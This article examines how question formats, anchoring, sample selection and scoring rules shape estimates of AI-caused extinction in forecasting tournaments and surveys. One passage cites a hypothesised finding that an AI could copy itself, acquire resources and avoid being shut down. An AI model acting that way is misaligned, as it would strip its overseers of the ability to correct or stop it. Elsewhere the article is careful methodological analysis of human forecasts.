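The follow-up changed the question format and added reference events, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed. To separate the two effects, the institute would need two more groups, one that answered in percentages after seeing the reference events and one that filled in "1 in X" without seeing them.

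The answer format may itself affect people's estimates. As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%, which few people would think of typing. In the "1 in X" format, making an estimate ten times smaller takes one extra zero. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for chances below 1% because percentages would need decimals.

The same guide reports that people generally find a risk less alarming as "5%" than as "1 in 20". If so, someone who wants to convey slight worry would have to give a smaller chance in the "1 in X" format than as a percentage, which would push answers in the direction the institute observed. But in most of this research, people react to a number they are given, which is a different task from producing one.

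The research on reactions is also less consistent than the advice suggests. According to the guide, people judge a risk to be lower when it is written as a frequency with a small first number than when the same risk is written with a larger one. *1-in-X bias*, which reports five experiments with 975 adults on the risk of catching a disease, describes the opposite effect, in which "1 in 12" seems more likely than "3 in 36". Neither result can be converted into a correction factor for extinction estimates.

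*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) comes closer to separating the two changes. A risk ladder is a list of hazards arranged by how likely they are. In three studies, people estimated the likelihood of various hazards on different scales, such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000", and some saw a ladder or a set of comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and seeing the comparisons did not weaken this effect.

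The comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common hazards changed less. However, they did not make people's numbers agree better with their own ratings on other scales. Comparisons can therefore bring an average closer to the truth without making one person's answer a better measure of what that person thinks. If the result carries over to extinction, the change of format and the list of examples probably both contributed to the drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the choice of format would still distort answers even with examples added.

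The list was also demanding to use, because the institute's respondents had to place their answer among several "1 in X" figures with different denominators. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing such figures. The respondents had also answered the question once before, and *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects* found that giving people surveys in succession can anchor their later answers. Respondents may have stayed too close to their earlier figures, or taken the new list as a hint that those figures were too high.

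### What the very low answers mean

In a further survey, the institute removed the lowest of its examples. Several respondents then chose the lowest remaining number. Karger told Rodriguez that these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say they think the risk is very low.

Suppose a respondent picks 1 in 10 million when that is the lowest option on the list, and 1 in 300,000 when that is the lowest (both figures are invented). Her second answer is more than thirty times higher, but both times she has ranked extinction as less likely than everything else on the list, so neither number is suitable for a cost-benefit calculation.

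This can't be the whole explanation, because "several" respondents need not include the middle one, whose answer sets the median. Both medians in the original follow-up were also below the 1-in-10-million chance of a newborn becoming president, so the middle respondent did not simply copy that example, but may still have used it as a starting point. The 1978 study of causes of death found a clear case of anchoring, in which the figure that researchers supplied changed the average estimate for botulism by a factor of about four, but this is far smaller than a factor of 750,000.

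The percentage scale may also have inflated the first set of answers. A person who thinks only in whole percentages can't report anything between zero and 1%. But the median for extinction was 5%, and anyone who found that too high could have chosen a whole percentage from 1% to 4%. To explain that median, the scale would also have to draw people's answers upwards, as the log-odds model describes.

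The working paper *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) gives some support for such a pull. It finds that people's reported beliefs depend on a default set by the question's design, even though the default contains no information about the answer. The effect appears in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official surveys of expected inflation, and it persists when people are paid in a way that encourages honest reporting.

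The log-odds formula shows how much a default could matter if it acts as the crossover point, the probability towards which answers drift. Suppose that someone believes a risk is 1 in 10,000 and that k, the strength of her response to her own belief, is 0.4. She reports about 2.5% if the crossover is 50%, and about 1 in 630,000 if it is 1 in 10 million. These reports differ by a factor of about 15,000 for the same belief. The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured a default for questions about extinction, but the example shows that the percentage scale and the list of examples could distort answers in opposite directions, with the belief somewhere in between.

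Some people who give a probability may not mean it precisely. Karger recalls an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. By his account, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then suggested about 15%. Someone who uses numbers this way could mean "unlikely" by either "15%" or "1 in 30 million". Asking her whether she thought extinction was more or less likely than some familiar event would reveal more about her view than the figure does.

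Of these explanations, the loose use of numbers fits the widest range of evidence, because it explains both the high percentages and the choice of whichever example came last. But it gives no way to recover a probability from the answers. The follow-up is strong evidence against treating 5% as the public's considered estimate, and equally strong against replacing it with 1 in 15 million.

### Dates and numbers of births

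Participants in the first survey also estimated the year in which humanity would die out and the number of people who would be born from 2023 onwards. These estimates are not probabilities, so they offer a rough check on the probability answers. In a post written with the institute, Bridget Williams reports that the public's median estimate for the year of extinction was 2500.

If respondents meant that extinction was as likely as not by 2500, and the yearly risk were constant, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 11%, fairly close to the 5% they gave. At a constant rate of 1 in 15 million per 78 years, extinction would take about 800 million years to become as likely as not. Someone could believe both that the risk by 2100 is 1 in 15 million and that extinction will probably come by 2500, but only if they think nearly all the danger lies after 2100.

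The answers about births were even more pessimistic. The public's median was 9 billion births by 2500. At the current rate of roughly 130 million a year, the world would reach that number in about 69 years and have about 62 billion births by 2500. Falling birth rates could explain part of the gap, and the superforecasters' and experts' medians were also only a quarter to a third of 62 billion. But Williams cites a projection in which more than 9 billion people are born before 2200 even though fertility falls to 1.2 children per woman, far below today's level.

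The years and births therefore agree better with the percentages than with the "1 in X" answers. This is some reason to doubt that the respondents privately thought extinction almost impossible, but a weak one, because the institute did not ask the public to explain their answers. A reader of Williams's post suggests that people heard the word "extinction", pictured a scenario or two, and guessed a year. If so, the question led them to imagine the disaster happening rather than consider whether it would.

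### Whether experts are less affected

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the question format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the effect on superforecasters were half as large as the effect on the public on a logarithmic scale, their median estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI would fall to about 1 in 200,000.

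Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the follow-up question on experts or superforecasters, and no such test appears to have been published since. He acknowledges that the tournament used the standard way of asking, with little attention to the choice of scale and examples.

The tournament's forecasts offer some indirect evidence. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of individual answers, found that in one set of 161 forecasts, 13 were no higher than about 1 in 8 trillion. Some participants, mostly superforecasters, entered exactly zero. The question did not prevent these people from giving very small answers. But a forecaster who enters zero for a risk that can't be ruled out is probably also using a number to mean "extremely unlikely", as the analysis interprets it, so a format can distort forecasts in ways that don't involve an aversion to decimals.

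AI researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed them about when machines would reach various abilities. Some questions fixed the probability, as in "by what year is there a 50% chance?", and others fixed the period, as in "how likely is it within 25 years?". Someone who answers "25 years from now" to the first should answer "50%" to the second. But in every prediction question, and in the pilot studies, the answers depended on which version people received. The survey's final estimates average the two versions, which is a reasonable compromise but can't show which version is closer to what the researchers believe.

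AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, found a similar problem with estimates of extinction. One survey question was about the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another was about the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second question had a higher median answer, even though it was narrower.

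It is incoherent for the same person to hold both beliefs, because every future in which uncontrolled AI causes extinction is also one in which AI causes extinction. The narrower probability therefore can't exceed the broader one. Someone who answered 4% to the broad question and 8% to the narrow one would be assigning a probability of minus 4% to AI causing extinction in any other way, such as through deliberate misuse. The same limit applies to medians. If each person's narrow estimate is no higher than their broad one, the median narrow estimate can't be higher than the median broad one.

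Two groups can give medians in the wrong order without anyone being inconsistent, since one group may happen to be more worried than the other. A wording effect like the one Tversky and Koehler found is also plausible, because only the narrower question names a specific route to disaster. That effect is unrelated to whether people answer in percentages or odds.

The definition of extinction may add to the problem. The tournament set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require a population of 8 billion to lose about 99.99994% of its members. In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo suspects that many forecasters were instead estimating the chance of losing 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 survivors. He thinks losses of that size are much more likely than extinction as the tournament defined it. He suggests also asking about several intermediate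 levels of loss. A forecaster who had already given a probability for 800,000 survivors would find it harder to give the same one for 5,000.

### Testing formats on known risks

Disagreement between formats shows that something is wrong, but researchers need questions with known answers to tell which format is better. Karger described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about events of low and moderate probability. Early results, based on forecasts from only a few hundred people, suggested that some methods produce more accurate estimates of unlikely events than others. Karger did not know whether the finding would hold, and the team does not appear to have published full results.

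Karger demonstrated the idea by asking Rodriguez for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer.

The reference event raised Rodriguez's estimate by a factor of more than ten, so an example doesn't lower every answer. It can help when a person knows something about how two risks compare. Rodriguez could reason from lightning to bee stings because both kill individuals in the same country, often enough for the deaths to be counted. Comparing the probability of extinction with that of being struck by lightning is much harder, and a person who can't do it gains little from the example except a number to stay close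 to.

Karger accepts that known death rates are an imperfect stand-in for extinction. He proposes moving toward extinction gradually through intermediate questions, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning in 50 years' time. Past death rates still help with that question, but a forecaster also has to allow for changes in technology. If one question format kept producing better answers as the past became less informative, that would be a reason to prefer it for extinction, though a weaker one the more extinction differs from the tested questions.

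Morris says the institute also planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers set the true chance of each event. The institute also considered asking people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value. Stan Pinsent, in a comment on the same post, suggests asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a number. Both ideas make people think about the size of the probability before they choose its digits, though the comparison values or ranges could become anchors.

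Paying for accuracy may also help. Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them about events whose outcomes would soon be known. One group had no financial incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one.

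Only the third arrangement can work for extinction, because it doesn't require anyone to wait for the outcome. But it rewards people for matching the superforecasters' answers, including any error caused by the question format. If asking in percentages makes superforecasters report 0.38% when they believe something lower, a respondent paid to match their answers would earn the most by reporting 0.38% too.

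## What experts, superforecasters and the public say about AI catastrophe

Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, so it is a good place to look for the effects of mishandled small probabilities. If difficulty with small probabilities produced the headline figures, it should also have affected the answers about other dangers and dates.

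### The tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts worked on AI, and the others on nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Karger described the procedure in the podcast episode published by Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first gave their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. The organisers paid cash prizes to those whose teammates found their explanations most useful.

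In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar gives the final medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

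Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts show what they thought four years ago.

Estimates varied far more within each group than between the two medians, which differed by a factor of eight. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the AI experts' estimates were between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two were far lower. Whether someone is an AI expert is therefore a poor predictor of their estimate.

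Months of debate changed few minds. In their private forecasts, the AI experts had given a median of 6% for extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but in log-odds it only fell from 2.5 to 2.1. Karger puts little weight even on this change, because AI safety was in the news at the time and many experts had dropped out. He recalls arguments that stalled after an expert cited the risk estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

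### AI researchers and the public

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered one of several versions of its extinction question, which asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The question set no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction, so the median of 5% doesn't show that these researchers were more worried than the tournament's AI experts, who said 3%.

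Polls of the public often ask about priorities instead of probabilities. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A person can agree with this statement while assigning almost any probability to extinction from AI. The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one by 2100, yet they gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. In the final survey, they put nuclear war first when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

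In other polls, people rate the likelihood of extinction in words rather than numbers. In a second YouGov poll from 2023, 44% of respondents thought AI was somewhat or very likely to end the human race at some point, and 70% thought the same of nuclear war. AI came seventh out of nine threats, below asteroids. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities that year, 66% of people considered extinction from AI "not at all likely" within ten years, and 46% within fifty. When asked to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI.

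In all these polls, the public fears nuclear war more than AI. The institute's public sample, answering in percentages, gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction by 2100 from each. That sample may have had different views, or people who think in whole percentages may be unable to express a ranking they would readily give in words.

Kestin and Soares measured how an audience's answers changed over about an hour. In March 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range,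 and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Much of the change in estimates came from people new to the subject. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Before the talk, people who knew more about the topic had given much the same estimates as people who knew less.

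The audience's starting median was ten times the AI researchers' 5%, for several possible reasons. Attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and the survey told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The lowest of its seven ranges was "under 5%", so someone who put the risk at 4% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 1 in 1,000,000. The middle range was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who had no idea. Before the talk, attendees rated their confidence in their answers at an average of only 2.7 on a five-point scale.

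Politeness may also explain part of the rise, because the respondents had just listened to a speaker argue for a high number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure but note that the survey was anonymous. A move from 50% to 70% has little to do with how people treat small probabilities.

### What the same people said about natural risks

If people who answer in percentages were unwilling to go much below 1%, an expert who thought extinction from AI was almost impossible might still report 1% or 3%. She would do the same for every other remote danger.

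The tournament participants' estimates had no general floor near 1%. They also estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes other than disease, such as asteroid impacts. The median was 0.004% among the experts and 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, among the superforecasters. The AI experts' estimate for extinction from AI was 750 times the experts' estimate for these natural causes, and the superforecasters' estimate for AI was almost 90 times their own estimate for natural causes.

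The superforecasters' medians for earlier dates show how carefully they could handle small numbers:

| Extinction caused by | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural events other than disease | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The three periods were about 8, 28 and 78 years long. The superforecasters' estimates of natural risk work out to about 0.00005% a year for each period, as expected if the background danger is constant. Compression of the kind Zhang and Maloney describe would have made the estimates grow more slowly than the periods. With k = 0.6, a period ten times as long would have raised the reported risk only about fourfold, but the superforecasters raised theirs almost elevenfold.

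The superforecasters also put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, so they were willing to give tiny probabilities for AI when they thought a disaster was implausible so soon. The AI experts gave 1 in 5,000 for the same date, which is 200 times as high but still far below 1%.

Perhaps the two groups believed much the same thing about AI, and the experts' answers drifted further towards the middle of the scale. The natural risks allow a rough test. With a crossover of 50%, the experts' log-odds for AI extinction by 2100 were about 62% as far from the middle as the superforecasters'. If the experts had pulled their natural-risk answers in by the same proportion, they would have reported about 0.19%. They reported 0.004%, nearly fifty times less. (Karger gives this figure for the experts without separating out the AI specialists, so the comparison is not exact.)

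Most of the disagreement also concerns probabilities too large for a floor to matter. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a crude estimate of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to cause extinction. The result is 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters, a small difference. The groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen at all, with medians of 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters.

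Naming separate causes does not seem to have inflated the superforecasters' estimates either. Their medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, disease and other natural events add up to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians need not add up, and the 1% includes causes that nobody asked about separately, but if the superforecasters had exaggerated every listed danger, the sum would more likely have been above 1% than below it.

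A weakness of the comparison with natural risks is that they are much easier to estimate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out every 78 years, our chance of surviving for 300,000 years would have been less than one in a million billion. At the superforecasters' rate, it would have been about 85%. Anyone who does this calculation will reject 1% without needing a feel for small numbers. Ord had also published an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural existential risk over a century, and participants received background information on each topic. Some may have started from a number they had read and scaled it to the length of the period.

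Forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate from, as they do with asteroid impacts. Enke and Graeber found that people's answers drift further towards the middle when they are less sure of them, so a forecaster could be accurate about asteroids and still report too high a risk from AI. The tournament therefore shows that forecasters can go below 1%, but it doesn't rule out a distortion that appears only when they have nothing to calculate from. The public's estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million under a different question format, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

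The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. This could reflect a distortion in the estimates, if some people use bigger numbers than others. But Karger thinks the correlation may reflect beliefs about how fragile the world is, or an expectation that AI will make the other dangers worse. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

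### Different expectations about the future

The two groups agreed surprisingly well about what AI would be able to do. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, while the superforecasters expected one in 2060. They disagreed much more about its effects. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%.

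After the tournament, the organisers asked some of the participants how likely human extinction was by 2100 if certain things happened by 2070:

| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same people's tournament forecasts for AI extinction) | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AI can cheaply replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| World output rises more than 15% above its previous peak in one year | 1% | 3% | 3 |

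Only 21 to 23 experts answered, and the later questions did not define extinction. Still, the ratio between the two groups' estimates falls by two-thirds when both assume explosive economic growth. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from different expectations about how much AI will transform the economy. Difficulty with small probabilities would not make the gap shrink this way.

The institute then tried to find the source of the disagreement directly. In April and May 2023, it brought together eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven who were not, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to pin down what divides them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the result. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts, recommended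 by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider existential risk a priority.)

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

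Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if there were no such finding. One of the top cruxes would be expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups' estimates.

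Extending the period to a thousand years brought the two sides much closer. The median probability of a broader set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, a large fall in population, and very low well-being, was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group estimated that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics estimated 2450.

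If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.3%. Their estimate for existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%. They must have thought this century much safer than later ones, or expected most of the bad outcomes to fall short of an existential catastrophe, or both. People who answered 30% to one of the questions were not just in the habit of giving small numbers. Many of them regarded their own estimates of existential risk as worryingly high.

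Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the summary objects that this willingness reflects a different worldview only if the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, and that otherwise it could be special pleading for a conclusion they already hold. The project did not test this.

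Differences of this kind explain the pattern better than a shared difficulty with small probabilities, because they predict agreement about asteroids and disagreement about AI. But they don't show which starting point is right. The project chose its participants for their extreme disagreement, so the gap of about 20 percentage points is not evidence about opinion in general.

### Who chose to take part

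About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Attendees are likely to have heard the case for AI risk at length, and people who already worry about it are likely to go. If the organisers had recruited at random from AI laboratories and university departments, the experts' median estimate of the risk might well have been lower.

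The AI Impacts survey is a partial check on this, since it sampled AI researchers far more widely and still found a median of 5%. Karger is similarly reassured by how closely the tournament's figures match earlier expert surveys. But the results of all these studies depend on who agrees to answer. For example, 600 researchers might think the risk is 1% and 400 might think it is 10%. If a tenth of the first group and a fifth of the second reply to a survey, the organisers will receive 60 answers of 1% and 80 of 10%. Even if everyone answers honestly, they will report a median of 10%, when the median for all 1,000 researchers is 1%.

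The tournament's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.5%, about seven times the superforecasters' estimate. The gap between experts and superforecasters was similar for AI, at eightfold. Specialists may know of dangers that generalists miss, but people may also choose to study a danger because it alarms them.

Selection could also have made the gap between experts and superforecasters look smaller than it is. Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He also says that three superforecasters turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions not worth their time. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

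Over half of the experts (51%) and 19% of the superforecasters left partway through. One reader of the institute's announcement argues that joining such a project was a much stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed to the end may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. This is plausible but untested. The dropouts make the fall in the experts' median from 6% to 3% especially hard to interpret, because a median can fall without anyone changing their mind if enough worried people leave.

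None of these effects involves misjudging a probability. A sample can be badly unrepresentative even if each member reports exactly what she believes, and correcting each answer for a psychological bias would not make the sample more representative.

### Predicting other people's answers

Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant ones. For the long-range questions, the organisers therefore used what they call reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, which earned no direct reward, and also predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say, with rewards for the best predictions.

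The people who were best at this gave lower risks. The table compares the top fifth in each group with the whole group:

| Caused by AI, by 2100 | Superforecasters, top fifth | All superforecasters | AI experts, top fifth | All AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |

The lower figures may be more accurate. People who understand what others think may have weighed more of the arguments, and some evidence links skill at reciprocal scoring to accuracy on short-range questions. Hadshar thinks the same could hold for long-range ones, in which case the lower estimates would deserve more weight.

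But the scores measure how well forecasters predict other people's opinions, not how well they understand AI. Suppose two forecasters assume that everyone else agrees with them. One thinks the risk of extinction is 0.4% and the other 5%. The first will predict the superforecasters' median of 0.38% almost perfectly and the second will overestimate it by a factor of thirteen, though neither has shown any insight into the danger.

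The detailed scores partly support this worry. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups did about equally well at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they had an advantage unrelated to AI. The top fifth of the AI experts was also only five people, so two or three different answers could have changed its median a great deal.

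In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Their own forecasts were extreme for distant dates but not for near ones. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that people seek evidence confirming their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. That may be right, but someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the questions resolved so far, participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

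## What forecasting records show about small probabilities

The usual reason to trust a forecaster on an open question is her record on resolved ones. If records could show who exaggerates small probabilities, a reader could adjust only those people's estimates of extinction risk downward. Whether records can show this depends on how researchers grade forecasts and how many rare events the questions cover.

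### Two ways to grade a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts a 60% chance on Bashar al-Assad losing Syria's presidency by the end of 2017. The forecaster scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he loses it and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he keeps it. Anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

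The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. A forecast of 2.3% scores −ln(0.023) = 3.77, and one of 8.6% scores 2.45.

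Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting what she believes. They differ in how heavily they penalize a forecast near zero when the event happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 13.8 for 1 in 1,000,000, and infinite for zero. Under the Brier rule, all three penalties are between 0.98 and 1.

Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data that Friedman and colleagues studied. The researchers had to alter these forecasts before applying the logarithmic rule, because it gives an infinite penalty when such a forecast is wrong.

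Neither the logarithmic nor the Brier scoring rule penalizes a forecaster much for overestimating the probability of an unlikely event that doesn't happen. A forecaster who reports 1% for a one-in-a-million event will usually lose about 0.01 under the logarithmic rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule.

### Whether a record can expose a 1% floor

In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no track record would reveal a habit of overstating tail risks, the risks of very unlikely, extreme events. For example, one forecaster might put existential risk from AI at 1% and another at 1 in 1,000,000. Even if the first has the better record, she may have earned it on everyday questions while exaggerating rare dangers by orders of magnitude.

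Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The exact forecaster always reports that probability, while the cautious forecaster reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. They estimate that the exact forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier rule.

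These numbers depend on the assumption that the questions' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one question in a hundred would then have a true probability below 1%, so the two forecasters give the same kind of answer to the other 99.

The arithmetic goes as follows. On the rare questions, the floor costs the cautious forecaster an average of about 0.0025 under the logarithmic rule and 0.000033 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all the questions, the cost is a hundred times smaller:

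| Scoring rule | Average cost of the floor per question | Questions needed for chance variation to shrink to that size |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.000025 | 160 million |
| Brier | 0.00000033 | 900 billion |

The last column uses Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of about 0.1 for the variance of a single score. The standard deviation of an average over N questions is then √(0.1/N), and the column gives the N at which this equals the value in the middle column. A 95% chance of telling the forecasters apart would take several times as many questions, but the orders of magnitude match Narayanan and Kapoor's.

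A second assumption is that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, so one of them may get luckier events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the 99 in every hundred where the floor makes no difference, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, which is a thousand times fewer than a hundred million but still far too many for a person to answer.

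So Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the records that forecasters usually have, which come from questions chosen for their general interest. But the thought experiment doesn't support their broader conclusion that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable", because a researcher can choose different questions.

### Three hundred unlikely events

Suppose a researcher asks a forecaster only about events that seem very unlikely. The forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If 1% was the right probability for every event, the chance that none would happen was 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. This is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the researcher could conclude that the forecasts were too high.

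How often the test works depends on the true probabilities:

| True chance of each event | Chance that none of the 300 happens |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events. If the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000, almost certainly none will happen, and a researcher can conclude that 1% was too high. If the true chance is 0.5%, at least one will usually happen, and the researcher can't draw that conclusion, because one event or none would happen about 20% of the time even if 1% were correct. Three hundred questions can therefore expose a forecaster who exaggerates small probabilities a hundredfold, but will mostly miss one who doubles them.

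The choice of scoring rule also matters. Over 300 events that never happen, forecasts of 1% receive a total penalty of 3.0 under the logarithmic rule, while forecasts of 1 in 10,000 receive 0.03. The difference is about 3, so it is twenty times as likely that none of the events happen if the lower forecasts are right, and this result adds 3 to their log-odds. Under the Brier rule, the total penalty for the 300 forecasts of 1% is only 0.03. The forecast about Assad receives five times that penalty even if it comes true, so the floor would hardly affect a ranking based on Brier scores across all kinds of questions.

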